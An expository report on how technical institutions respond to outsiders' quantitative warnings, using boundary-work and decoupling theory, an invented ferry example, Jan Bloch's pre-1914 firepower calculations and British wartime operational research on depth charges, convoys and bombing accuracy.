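# How technical institutions respond to quantitative warnings from outsiders

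## What is a quantitative outsider warning, and what does it mean to absorb one?

Armies, hospitals, regulators and technology companies all work from expectations about what is safe and what will happen next. Sometimes a person outside the profession brings them figures meant to show that an expectation is wrong. In the 1890s a banker, Jan Bloch, calculated for Europe's generals what modern rifles would do to an attack across open ground. In 2020 physicists who study airborne particles told the World Health Organization that COVID-19 spread through the air. Some warnings changed practice within months, others took decades or had no effect, and many were wrong. Explaining these differences requires carefully defining what counts as a warning and what counts as heeding one.

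### Outsiders, warnings and absorption

An outsider is a person without standing in the profession or institution that receives the warning. This is a matter of degree, and the same person can be an insider elsewhere. The physicist John Tyndall was a well-established Victorian scientist and a professor at the Royal Institution in London. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses, but to the engineers who also advised the Board, he was an outsider. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, recounts that the engineers' recommendations prevailed and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

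A quantitative warning is a claim, based on data or calculation, that an institution's current practice or expectation will lead to harm or serious error. For example, a count of steering failures per ten thousand ferry crossings, together with a claim about the maintenance schedule, is a quantitative warning, while the statement that the ferries are badly maintained is a complaint.

An institution absorbs a warning when it changes what it does, and not only what it says, because of the warning. Institutions change for many reasons, so a reform ten years after a warning may have nothing to do with it. In partial absorption, the institution adopts the number, the vocabulary or a formal rule but leaves its practice unchanged or does not address the warning's main point. Neither term implies that the outsider was right, because an institution can absorb a false alarm, with some harm, and can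 be right to reject a warning.

An invented case shows the possible outcomes. Suppose a ferry line makes 20,000 hour-long crossings a year and services each boat's steering gear after every 800 hours of running, which for most boats means every spring. A retired actuary who rides the ferries finds in the published incident logs that steering fails once in 10,000 crossings during the first 400 hours after a service, and five times in 10,000 after that. Half the crossings happen in each period, so the line should expect about six failures a year. Servicing every 400 hours would cut that to two but require twice as many services. The actuary writes to the managers.

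They may ignore the letter: nobody replies, nobody checks the sum, and the workshop carries on.

They may rebut it. An engineer points out that after a spring service the second 400 hours fall in autumn and winter, when rough water strains any boat's steering. A few boats happened to have an extra service in September, and they failed just as often. The rebuttal may contain mistakes, but the engineer has responded to the number.

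An institution may adopt a warning in words without changing its practice. For example, its annual report may add a chart of "hours since service" and its safety manual a 400-hour target, while the workshop hires no new mechanics and still services the steering gear every 800 hours.

They may adopt it in practice, and the workshop services every boat at 400 hours.

Or they may adopt it for another purpose. The actuary's table makes newly serviced gear look very reliable, so the managers cancel the daily steering check for the first 400 hours after servicing to save wages.

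Only the new workshop schedule counts as full absorption. The chart, the target and the cancelled check are partial absorption, because the managers used the number but disregarded the actuary's point. A passenger would struggle to tell the difference, because the annual report reads the same whatever the workshop does.

### Who gets to count as an expert

One reason competent people may not check an outsider's calculation is that their profession has to decide whose calculations are worth checking, and it has a stake in the decision. The sociologist Gieryn called this boundary work. Scientists credit science with selected characteristics (of its people, methods, knowledge, values or organisation) and so draw a social line that classes some rival as "non-science".

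The selected characteristics depend on the rival. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like the study of Homer, when he argued against engineers and mechanics. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science really is all of these things. A profession can therefore sincerely reject one outsider as a mere theorist and the next as a mere collector of facts.

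Gieryn expects boundary work when a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, keep authority to itself, or avoid blame for how others use its work. An outsider with figures will usually run into the wish to keep authority. Labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur" serve that wish, and they can turn a person who had some claim to be an insider into an outsider, so outsider status can be partly a result of the dispute.

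Gieryn's example is phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Its champion there, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist until about 1820. Anatomists at the medical school objected that Combe had religious ambitions and appealed to popular opinion instead of to specialists. The philosopher William Hamilton went beyond these objections to Combe himself and tested his claim that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, to which Hamilton's exact measurements were irrelevant. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science never created a phrenological section.

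So boundary work can exclude people who deserve to be excluded, and a real refutation can come with snobbery. Physiological psychologists later absorbed some ideas from Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but never admitted Combe to their field. A profession may absorb part of an outsider's case without accepting the outsider, so rude remarks about the person are poor evidence of what happened to the idea.

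### Rules on paper and work on the floor

The ferry line with a 400-hour target and an 800-hour workshop exaggerates something that sociologists regard as normal. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and stated goals) from its day-to-day work. They proposed that much of the formal structure exists because laws, professions and public opinion expect it, rather than to coordinate the work, as the usual theory held. An organisation with the expected parts looks prudent and gains support, whether or not the parts do anything. A firm puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not it enforces them. It hires economists to produce forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, and after a failure the managers can point to the forecasts as proof that they acted responsibly.

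The expected rules often fit the work badly, and enforcing them closely would document the misfit. Organisations avoid this through what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The rules stay in place, the staff do what the situation needs, and managers avoid examining the gap closely. For example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan predict that these organisations will keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum, and that outside bodies such as accrediting agencies will go along with this.

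An outsider's warning very often consists of outcome data, which a decoupled organisation has arranged not to look at. The easiest response is to add another formal element, such as a target or a committee, and leave the work unchanged. Meyer and Rowan place organisations along a range, from producers whose customers can judge the output and whose success depends on efficiency, to schools and government agencies, whose output is hard to appraise. They expect decoupling at the second end. They do not consider it fraudulent, since people who assume good faith in one another may do better work than people under constant inspection. Their paper presents a theory with illustrations and closes by proposing studies that might test it.

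### Why weak professions count

Professions do not dislike numbers as such, and some rely on them heavily. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that strict numerical rules are more a sign of weak authority than of power or scientific maturity. In his account, an elite that is sure of its position can ask others to trust its judgement, while a profession falls back on explicit rules of calculation when outsiders distrust it and it lacks the authority to hold them off.

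Porter (1996) gives American accountants as one example in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. In the 1920s and 1930s, their leading spokesmen insisted that accounts mislead without an expert's interpretation. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the US Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything.

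The other example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways and had long chosen its projects in a comfortable arrangement with congressmen who wanted them. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before any flood-control project could go ahead. Utility companies and railroads, which stood to lose business, sent people to the hearings to attack the Corps's sampling, freight forecasts and interest rates. Then a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought the Corps for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. In the end, a uniform method looked like the only way to prevent another such fight.

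The railroads and utilities were outsiders with numbers and an obvious stake in what those numbers showed. They won few disputes, by Porter's account, but their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its own discretion. They changed how the Corps justified dams far more than which dams it built, which makes this a large-scale case of partial absorption.

Porter's argument also gives a reason to expect resistance from secure professions, because standard measures move power outwards. In medicine and schooling, they strengthened drug regulators and school administrators against the doctors and teachers closest to the work. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the open, quantitative and adversarial regulation of the United States with a closed and informal British style. It criticizes the British style partly because the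 government did not create a database of affected cattle and herds during the mad cow epidemic. Officials who keep no such record also leave outsiders with little to check. But Porter notes that accounts can comply fully with the law and still be thoroughly misleading.

### Clarke and Eddy's four headings

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R.P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, wrote *Warnings* (2017) about disasters that an expert had foreseen and officials had failed to prevent, such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They call these experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed.

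Clarke and Eddy accept that most predictions of doom deserve no attention. For the others, an organisation has to hear the warning, believe it and act on it, and it can fail at each stage. Decision makers may behave as if the evidence were false even when they don't dispute it. When action is expensive and nothing like the event has happened before, Clarke and Eddy put the chance of action close to zero.

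Their tool for sorting warnings is the "Cassandra Coefficient", a set of 24 factors under four headings. The user scores each heading high, medium, low or absent, according to a review in The Washington Times (2017). Garber (2017) points out in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that the scoring rests on an analyst's subjective judgement, not a formula. Clarke described the headings to Big Think roughly as follows.

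| Heading | What Clarke and Eddy look for |
|---|---|
| The warner | A recognised expert who works from data, has not predicted disasters before and feels personally responsible for speaking up; often strident, and off-putting, once ignored |
| The decision maker | No one person clearly has the job of responding, or the person in charge has another agenda or cannot follow the science |
| The issue | It has never happened before, it is complex, it would demand enormous changes, or it sounds ridiculous |
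| The critics | They reject the warning without disputing the data, have a paid interest, or wait for a standard of proof that will come too late |

The scheme is good at naming reasons why warnings are neglected, but it is less clear that it can identify the warnings worth heeding. In *Book review* (2018), a professional investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor applied the factors to one of the book's own cases, the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The warner scored high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, so the Madoff warnings would have had somewhat low priority.

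One problem with the coefficient is that it combines two questions, whether a warner is right and whether people are likely to ignore the warner. An abrasive manner or an outlandish-sounding claim affects whether people ignore a warning, but neither makes it true, and both are common among cranks. Clarke's own summaries differ in the same way. Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning was the most important determinant. But in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke listed ideology, existing agendas, the size of the problem and its apparent novelty among the stronger reasons why people ignore experts, and all of those concern the audience or the issue. The factors also come from warnings that had already proved right, so they cannot show how many false alarms share them.

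Clarke also defines a warner more narrowly than this report defines an outsider. At a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he ruled out "any old person off the street" and said a warner must be an acknowledged expert in the field. That would exclude Bloch, a banker who wrote about infantry.

### Six questions

The sociologists explain why institutions resist or decouple, and Clarke and Eddy list what goes wrong in particular cases. Six questions, drawn partly from both, apply to any warning, whether it goes to a general staff or an AI company.

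1. Could the institution check the number itself? This takes data, skill and a willingness to look. Clarke says that Cassandras typically hand their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong, which only helps if someone takes up the offer.

2. How soon would events test it? The climate scientist James Hansen, who expects seas to rise much faster than the UN's estimates, met the objection that this was not proper scientific method. Hansen replied that a proper experiment would require melting Greenland. An error in the ferry timetable shows up within a season.

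3. Did it come with an affordable action? The actuary asked for extra services. A demand to scrap the fleet, on the same evidence, would have been a different warning.

4. Did it threaten doctrine, status or income? Gieryn's anatomists had reputations and university posts at stake, and a warning can be arithmetically simple and still imply that senior people have spent their careers doing harm.

5. Was there a sponsor, meaning a person with authority inside the institution who took up the outsider's case? None of Clarke and Eddy's 24 factors covers such a person, although a sponsor can get a hearing for an outsider who has no way of demanding one.

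6. Was there outside pressure, from courts, legislators, rivals, customers or the press? Porter's engineers adopted numerical rules because of it. Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests that pressure may also produce a rule for show, so it matters whether those applying the pressure could see the work as well as the paperwork.

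## Why did Europe's armies set aside Jan Bloch's figures on firepower?

Jan Bloch (1836–1902) came from a Polish-Jewish family in Radom, in the Russian part of Poland, and made his fortune in railways and banking. According to a biographer quoted in Herrmann's *The Great War* (2016), his interest in war began when he asked, on behalf of Warsaw's merchants, to see the plans for protecting the city. The plans covered only military matters, not how to feed, evacuate or treat the inhabitants. After years of study, Bloch published six volumes in Russian on the war of the future in 1898. A one-volume English abridgement appeared in 1899, with a long interview by the British journalist W. T. Stead.

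Stead asked how a banker could claim to be an authority on military matters. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, Bloch answered that outsiders often see the most, and that he had worked through the leading military writers and discussed his conclusions with officers in many countries. His artillery figures came from the Prussian general Rohne and the French colonel Langlois, and his figures on infantry assaults came from the Russian general Skugarevski. Soldiers could therefore check nearly everything he said about weapons, and they mostly disputed the conclusions he drew from it rather than the information itself.

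### Four hundred men against a trench

Bloch thought the magazine rifle had changed war more than any other weapon. Older bullets flew in a high arc and passed over most of the ground between the rifle and its target. The new ones flew so flat that they would hit anyone standing within about 660 yards. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and he carried 170 cartridges, compared with 84 for a Russian soldier in 1877. Smokeless powder hid him while he fired.

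Bloch used such figures to work out what would happen to an assault. Suppose 400 men have crept to within 225 paces of a trench without loss, and 100 men hold the trench. The defenders show only their heads and hands, about an eighth of their height. The attackers have to run upright, so they shoot badly, and their rear ranks cannot shoot at all. By Skugarevski's figures, 326 attackers fall on the way and 74 arrive to fight the 100 defenders with bayonets. By French estimates, an attacking force needed eight men for each defender to arrive on equal terms. The two great alliances could each mobilise a little over five million men, so neither could expect such odds except at a few points.

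The result depends heavily on how well the defenders shoot. Skugarevski also reckoned that a defending force could wipe out an equal number of attackers at about this range with the six cartridges in each man's magazine, or one hit for every six shots. At that rate, 100 defenders would need about 20 shots each to hit 326 men, and a practised man could fire that many in well under a minute. Yet Bloch reports that in nineteenth-century wars it had taken between about 8 and 164 shots to disable one man. At the worst of those rates, 100 defenders who fired every cartridge they carried would hit about 104 attackers, and nearly 300 would reach the trench. The comparison is harsh on Bloch, since whole battles include a lot of wild firing at long range. But his arithmetic still assumed something about how frightened men behave, and officers thought they knew more about that than he did.

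His artillery estimate has a different weakness. He calculated that 10,000 men advancing 2,200 yards in loose order would meet 1,450 rounds, which would scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, and that 10,330 of these would hit someone. He concluded that every man might be hit. But if the hits fell at random, some men would be hit several times and roughly a third not at all. The attack would still fail, so the error hardly affects his conclusion.

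Bloch concluded that everybody would dig in. The spade would matter as much as the rifle, battles would last for days without a decision, and a belt of ground that nobody could cross would separate the armies. After terrible early losses, commanders would give up attacking, and the war would become a test of how long each society could feed and pay for its army.

Bloch, drawing on his expertise as an economist, calculated that ten million men at ten francs a day would cost the five main powers £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year. That was more than the cost of all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to the Russo-Turkish war of 1877–78, about £1,250 million. In 1895 Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days without imported wheat, and mobilisation would take at least half of its strong farm workers off the land. Bloch knew of only one recent government attempt to study such matters.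 A French minister, Burdeau, appointed a committee of economists to work out how the population would eat in wartime, but the military authorities objected and the inquiry stopped.

### A welcome at The Hague

Peace campaigners took up the book at once. Tsar Nicholas II, who had called in August 1898 for a conference on armaments, seems to have taken it seriously, and Farrugia (2013), in *Failure of Imagination?*, credits Bloch with helping to persuade him. Bloch attended the 1899 conference at The Hague and gave copies to the delegates. The powers agreed on rules about poison gas and the peaceful settlement of disputes, but not on disarmament.

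Bloch had an unusually powerful sponsor in the Tsar, who sent the book to the Russian War Ministry at his request. By Bloch's account, a council of experts there found some mistakes but wanted every staff officer to have a copy. The council disagreed strongly with him only about the bayonet. Bloch pointed out that bladed weapons had caused about one per cent of German deaths in the war of 1870–71, but General Dragomirov, a veteran who believed the bayonet would always decide battles, condemned that part of the work. Recommending the book required little of the army, however, and Russia was at war with Japan by 1904.

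Bloch's association with peace activists did not help him with other governments. The head of the German delegation, Count Münster, wrote to his chancellor that the conference had attracted a political "rabble", in which he included Bloch, whom he called a baptised Jew, alongside Stead and the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner. Suttner said that Bloch was no more an apostle of peace than Newton was an apostle of gravitation. But her movement needed an argument that did not rest on morals, and his was the best available. According to *Excerpts from Cooper.PACIFISM*, peace activists before 1914 argued that technology had made victory impossible and that war belonged in a museum. Bloch paid for a museum of war, which opened in Lucerne in 1902.

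### What the officers replied

Most German officers regarded Bloch as a dilettante whose mistakes no seasoned soldier would make, according to the historian Roger Chickering, whom Farrugia cites. Hans Delbrück, the leading German historian of war and a civilian himself, called the work uncritical and amateurish. But Herrmann reports that Delbrück found the descriptions of combat realistic and agreed that the generals had no settled idea of what a future battle would look like. Delbrück's best objection was that even if Bloch had proved great battles futile, war itself might not be, because generals could go back to the methods of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries and wear an enemy down slowly.

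British officers could compare Bloch's figures with their own war. From October 1899 they were fighting the Boers, South African farmers who in the first months stopped several British frontal attacks with modern magazine rifles. In July 1901, while the war continued, Bloch presented his case at the Royal United Services Institution in London, where British officers met to debate their profession. According to History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, he warned them that offensives in a major European war would fail and that only exhaustion would end it.

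C. E. Webber, one of the officers who responded to Bloch's case, did not reject it out of hand, but he doubted that any European power would follow Bloch's advice and trust its neighbours' common sense. He thought that peoples stirred up by the gutter press would go to war whatever the evidence. Michael Welch, who reviewed these debates in War in History in 2000, found that soldiers tended to concede that Bloch's mathematics might be right but feared his message would harm morale.

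Colonel Maude had already expressed that fear bluntly in a National Review article, which the Timaru Herald's *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901) summarised for New Zealand readers. Maude wrote that British attacks in the first battles had succeeded, with losses that were light by the standards of earlier wars. In his account, newspapers then took up Bloch's ideas and printed theories about avoiding losses, which reinforcements read on the voyage out, and the army lost its nerve. On one occasion, 300 Boers held up a brigade of 3,000. Maude thought an army should be judged by its capacity to bear losses, not to avoid them.

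Other soldiers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same war. Lord Roberts, the commander-in-chief, told an audience at the Bisley rifle ranges that month that troops who crossed open ground in close formation within 2,500 yards of enemy riflemen were courting death. The Evening Star's *War Notes from London* printed much of the speech. Roberts wanted men spread far apart, better marksmanship, careful use of cover and more initiative for junior commanders, and he said that the musketry regulations already reflected this. He expected close-range rifle fire to decide future battles as often as the bayonet had decided past ones. This change in practice agreed with Bloch about weapons, but Roberts credited the war for it. Meanwhile, a German general replied to Bloch in the Deutsche Revue that South Africa had taught practically nothing new.

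In a reply excerpted in *The Experts in War*, Bloch argued that soldiers set aside his figures because they relied on tradition and their training was hostile to original thought. That explanation is too simple, because they were rewriting their drill books at the time.

### The case for attacking anyway

The strongest case for the officers begins with Bloch's hit rates, which he had calculated even though he knew that men in battle had always shot far worse. Attackers would also not cross open ground in one rush. They would use woods and folds in the ground, or follow the Prussian general Janson's advice to move up in the dark, dig in, and assault the next day behind heavy artillery fire. As Bloch himself told Stead, better weapons had not made earlier battles bloodier, because armies had spread out in response.

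Whether a unit that has lost a third of its men keeps advancing or takes cover depends partly on what the men believe. If they believe that attacks are hopeless, they stop early, the attack fails, and the belief seems confirmed. A commander who taught Bloch's figures to his troops would help make the figures true, while an enemy who had never read them might keep going. No army could safely act on the warning unless its rivals did too. Attacks had also succeeded in South Africa, where British troops had taken both Boer capitals by June 1900.

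This is a serious argument, and the point about belief is correct. But morale affects how many men are willing to cross the ground and has very little effect on how much fire they meet there. South Africa was also a poor test of the most important part of Bloch's case. Roberts mentioned in his speech that forces smaller than Wellington's at Waterloo had held fronts of more than twenty miles, where Wellington had held three. Troops spread that thinly have open flanks, and the British could often go round them. Bloch was writing about millions of men on fortified frontiers, where there might be no way round.

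Armies could also do little in response to Bloch's warning. Spreading out the infantry or buying more spades would have addressed only a small part of it. Bloch wanted governments to accept that great wars no longer made sense, which would have left the officers in his audience without their main purpose. Welch suspected that Bloch knew this and was addressing the public and its politicians rather than the officers.

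### Bloch against 1914–18

Bloch predicted the fighting itself very well. Within a few months in 1914, the armies in the west were in trenches, which soon ran from the Vosges mountains to the sea, and the deadlock lasted until 1918. Casualties were as heavy as he had feared. The British, French and German armies had more than a million men killed, wounded, missing or captured in five months on the Somme in 1916. He was also right that the war would be long and that civilians' endurance would matter as much as soldiers' courage. The military historian Michael Howard called Bloch's book the first work of modern operational analysis, a forerunner of the operational research that scientists did for British commanders in the Second World War.

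Bloch got many smaller things wrong. He told Stead that ammunition would not give out, but by 1915 the armies were desperately short of shells. He expected 3-millimetre rifles forty times as effective as those of 1870, but the main armies went to war with calibres between 6.5 and 8 millimetres. His worst mistake was to think that Russia, his own country, could stand a great war better than any other power because it grew more grain than it ate. In 1917 bread shortages in the capital helped to bring down the Tsar, and Russia became the first of the great monarchies to fall. Bloch had warned that armies would take over the railways that carried food to the cities, but he did not give this enough weight when he judged Russia.

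Bloch is remembered for claiming that war had become impossible. Farrugia blames the audience for misreading this claim, and notes that the English publishers had forced the title on Bloch. The Spectator recognized in its November 1899 review that he was using "impossible" in a special sense, and the historian Grant Dawson, in *Preventing a Great Moral Evil* (2002), takes it to mean unthinkable. Bloch told Stead he meant that no modern state could fight to a decisive victory "except at the price of suicide". But in the same conversation he said flatly that there would be no war in the future, so his readers had some excuse for misreading him.

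Even the careful version of Bloch's argument was only partly right. He thought one or two massacres would permanently stop generals from attacking, but they kept attacking for four years. He doubted that states could raise the money or that nervous city populations would endure the hardship, but most did so for far longer than he expected. He predicted that famine and social collapse would end the war without a victor. Revolution did take Russia out of the war, and hunger wore Germany down. Herrmann even claims that 1918 brought neither victory nor defeat. Farrugia argues more convincingly that Germany's defeat was primarily military, though the collapse of support at home was also a major factor. By 1918 the attackers had tanks, aircraft and much better methods of aiming artillery at unseen targets, and the ground between the trenches was no longer impassable.

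After the war, British military writers such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart praised Bloch as a prophet whom the generals had ignored. William Robertson, Britain's most senior staff officer, had argued in 1916 that the army would need to replace its 1909 Field Service Regulations after the war. But Douglas Haig, who had commanded on the Somme, thought the war had confirmed their principles. He had helped write the regulations, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The forgotten lessons of First World War strategy* points out.

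## Why did British commanders accept scientists' statistics at sea and resist them in the bombing war?

Jan Bloch had to take his calculations to the general staffs from outside. Forty years later Britain's armed forces were employing civilians to do such calculations inside their own headquarters. In this work, called operational research, scientists studied the records of past operations and used statistics to improve the next ones. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), it grew out of radar. In September 1939 a party of researchers joined Fighter Command to see how well the new warning system worked in use, and by March 1945 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had 200 scientific officers doing this research.

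The physicist Patrick Blackett, who organised much of this work, described the method in a 1941 note. The scientists had to work near the operations room, because secrecy kept combat reports and track charts away from the research establishments. They would first find out what operations had achieved, which the staff often did not know, then explain the results using the known performance of the weapons, and only then propose new tactics. Blackett hoped this would help commanders avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

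These scientists were still outsiders to the military profession, though less so than Bloch. A section head ranked with a wing commander, below the staff officers he advised, but he could go directly to the commander-in-chief. Coastal Command, which protected shipping from submarines, set up its section in June 1941, and Bomber Command followed in September.

### Depth charges set for the wrong submarine

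German submarines, or U-boats, could travel only short distances under water before their batteries ran down, so they spent much of their time on the surface. When a U-boat saw an aircraft coming, it dived, and the aircraft dropped a line of depth charges that exploded at a preset depth. In 1941 that depth was 100 to 150 feet. In a review of the history *Blackett's War*, the naval analyst Brian McCue explains that on average 50 seconds passed between a U-boat's disappearance and the aircraft's arrival, and the setting matched the depth that a U-boat could reach in that time.

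E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, went through the attacks made up to August 1941. Only about one per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat, and another two and a half per cent had probably done so. Williams saw that it was a mistake to plan for the average U-boat, because in the 50 seconds it had to dive it would also have moved sideways, in a direction the crew could not know. Even a charge at the right depth would probably be in the wrong place. But in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the crew knew where it was. A 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet did no serious damage above 80 feet. The hull of a surfaced U-boat reached down only about 15 feet, so a charge set to 25 feet would catch it.

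Williams estimated that a visible or barely submerged U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. He also pressed for a stronger explosive, because the chance of a kill varied roughly with the volume of the lethal sphere. A 20 per cent larger radius would therefore raise that chance by more than 70 per cent.

Coastal Command's staff already agreed that surfaced boats mattered most, and a December 1939 paper had made the same point, but the depth-charge settings did not change. Walton, who has studied the Command's operational research, describes a long effort to persuade the Air Staff with evidence. Equipment caused much of the remaining delay. Charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, did not arrive until April 1942, because the Admiralty controlled the supply and put torpedoes and anti-aircraft shells ahead of the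 RAF's depth charges. According to the Air Ministry, the existing fuses could not fire shallower than 100 feet, and a 25-foot version arrived only in July 1942.

By the Air Ministry's count, 2 or 3 percent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal in 1941, and about 40 percent were by 1944. Williams's depth setting explains only part of the improvement. The historian Baxter emphasises Torpex, and training and aiming also improved over those years. In HistoryNet's popular account, American aircraft became five times as lethal "instantly" when they changed their setting from 75 feet to 25, but the British improvement was spread over three years.

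The scientists were not always right at sea either. They worked hard to promote one low-level bombsight that failed, and were pessimistic about another that turned out to be the only successful one. Meanwhile, crews who judged the release by eye sank more U-boats than crews who used a sight.

### The arithmetic of larger convoys

In January 1942 Blackett moved to the Admiralty to direct its operational research. His first task was to assess how well escort ships and aircraft protected convoys. In the records he noticed that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on the convoy's size, which nobody had asked him to study. If so, a ship was safer in a large convoy than in a small one, which contradicted naval doctrine.

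If each convoy on a route loses one ship on average, sailing the same ships in convoys of 60 instead of 30 cuts the loss rate from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent. In wartime, larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships partly because an attacking U-boat sank between 0.7 and 1.2 ships on average in convoys of every size from 15 ships upwards. It had limited torpedoes and limited time to fire them, so extra targets did not help it much. A convoy of 60 was also only slightly easier to find than a convoy of 30, and it gave the U-boats one chance of a sighting instead of the two they would have had with two convoys.

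Another analyst later worked out the geometry. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy and escorts guard its edge. If the ships keep the same spacing, the convoy's area grows in proportion to their number, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of that number. Doubling the number of ships therefore lengthens the perimeter by about 41 per cent. If six escorts can guard 30 ships, nine can guard 60 at slightly closer spacing, where two separate convoys would need twelve. The Navy could use the other three to hunt U-boats or to guard the convoy more closely.

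Before Blackett recommended larger convoys, according to McCue, he asked himself which size he would want his own children to sail in. His group completed the analysis over the winter of 1942–43, and the Admiralty began sailing larger Atlantic convoys that spring. In July 1944 more than 160 merchant ships crossed in a single convoy.

McCue says that losses then fell dramatically. But in May 1943 the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic, mainly because aircraft and escorts were sinking too many of them, so the effect of convoy size is hard to isolate. The finding also depended on German tactics. Naval researchers worried at the time that U-boats might start firing salvos into the mass of a convoy from a distance, which would have made a large, dense convoy a better target. The Germans did not adopt this tactic in time.

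The Admiralty had received a mathematical analysis of convoy defence during the First World War. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023) recounts that it was the work of Lieutenant-Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The Admiralty printed the analysis early in 1918, but nobody heeded it. Waters, who wrote the Naval Staff's history of the Battle of the Atlantic, found it in the Admiralty's vaults after 1945.

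### Whose bombers?

Blackett and Williams did much worse when they argued that heavy bombers should leave the attack on Germany to hunt U-boats.

They had a good way of estimating what such a transfer would achieve. The number of U-boats that aircraft sight should equal the area they search multiplied by the density of surfaced U-boats in it, and the area searched is flying hours times speed times the width of the strip that a crew can effectively watch. To use invented figures, aircraft that fly 2,000 hours at 120 miles an hour and watch a strip five miles wide search 1.2 million square miles. If there is one surfaced U-boat for every 20,000 square miles, they should make 60 sightings. If they make only 30, either the crews are missing half the boats or the U-boats have learned to dive sooner. Coastal Command's scientists used comparisons of this kind to judge their own equipment and to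 detect changes in German tactics.

The method worked best in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to reach the Atlantic from the French ports. In two papers of 1942, Williams argued that a fairly small force of long-range aircraft with good radar could attack every U-boat about once on each crossing. The commanders of Coastal Command wanted such an offensive. According to the Air Ministry's history, others in the services thought it a wasteful diversion from bombing Germany. McCue judges that Blackett's analyses "could gain no traction" here because the question was tied up with rivalry between the services, doctrine and relations with the Americans. The allocation ended up close to right only because the United States insisted on how its own bombers should be used.

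Air Marshal John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in 1943, later explained why he had opposed the scientists' case for sending more aircraft to the Bay of Biscay. He wrote that statistics were invaluable, but that nobody could forecast a battle or choose the weapons for it "by doing sums". He also called operational research "absolutely essential" to a modern air force. He welcomed scientists' help in using his aircraft better but objected when they told him how many he needed and where to send them.

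### What the photographs showed

Bomber crews flying to Germany at night had no precise navigational aids in 1941. They estimated their position from speed, heading and time, and reported afterwards whether they had hit the target. Reconnaissance photographs showed that some oil plants they had reported destroyed were still working. Churchill's personal scientific adviser, the physicist Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), asked for an investigation. A civil servant named Butt then compared more than 600 photographs taken from bombers in June and July 1941 with the crews' reports.

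Butt, who finished in August, found that one in three of the aircraft that had reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five with a full moon and one in fifteen with a new moon. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, and Butt did not count the crews who never claimed to have reached the target. Later studies supported him. Almost half the bombs the Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

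This warning led Churchill to raise the matter with the Chief of the Air Staff, and the same month Bomber Command's chief, Sir Richard Peirse, asked for a research section like those in the other commands. The section's scientists examined the navigators' logs from 178 sorties and found that on 61 per cent of them the navigator never obtained a fix on the aircraft's position.

A radio aid called Gee came into service in March 1942. In its first five months, the share of bombers reaching the target area rose from 33 to 44 per cent for German coastal towns, and from 23 to 29 per cent for inland towns outside the Ruhr. The more accurate Oboe system could guide only a few aircraft at a time. Basil Dickins, the head of the section, proposed that those few mark the target for the rest. His scientists estimated that raids led this way were at least three times as effective as earlier marked raids.

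Bomber Command therefore largely accepted Butt's finding about navigation. But the finding raised a larger question, whether a force that missed so often deserved so much of Britain's war production. The government responded by choosing targets that were easier to hit. This change had begun before Butt reported. Bottomley (1941), in *Letter, Norman Bottomley to Bomber Command, 9/7/41*, confirmed that the main effort would go against German transport and civilian morale. In February 1942 a new directive made morale the primary objective.

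### Cherwell's sums

On 30 March 1942 Cherwell sent Churchill a short paper that put numbers on this policy. German raids on British towns suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A heavy bomber would carry about 40 tons over the 14 or so sorties it was expected to survive, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain planned to build some 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If they dropped even half their bombs on built-up areas, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Germany's 58 largest towns had about 22 million inhabitants. Cherwell expected the loss of homes to break the German people's spirit.

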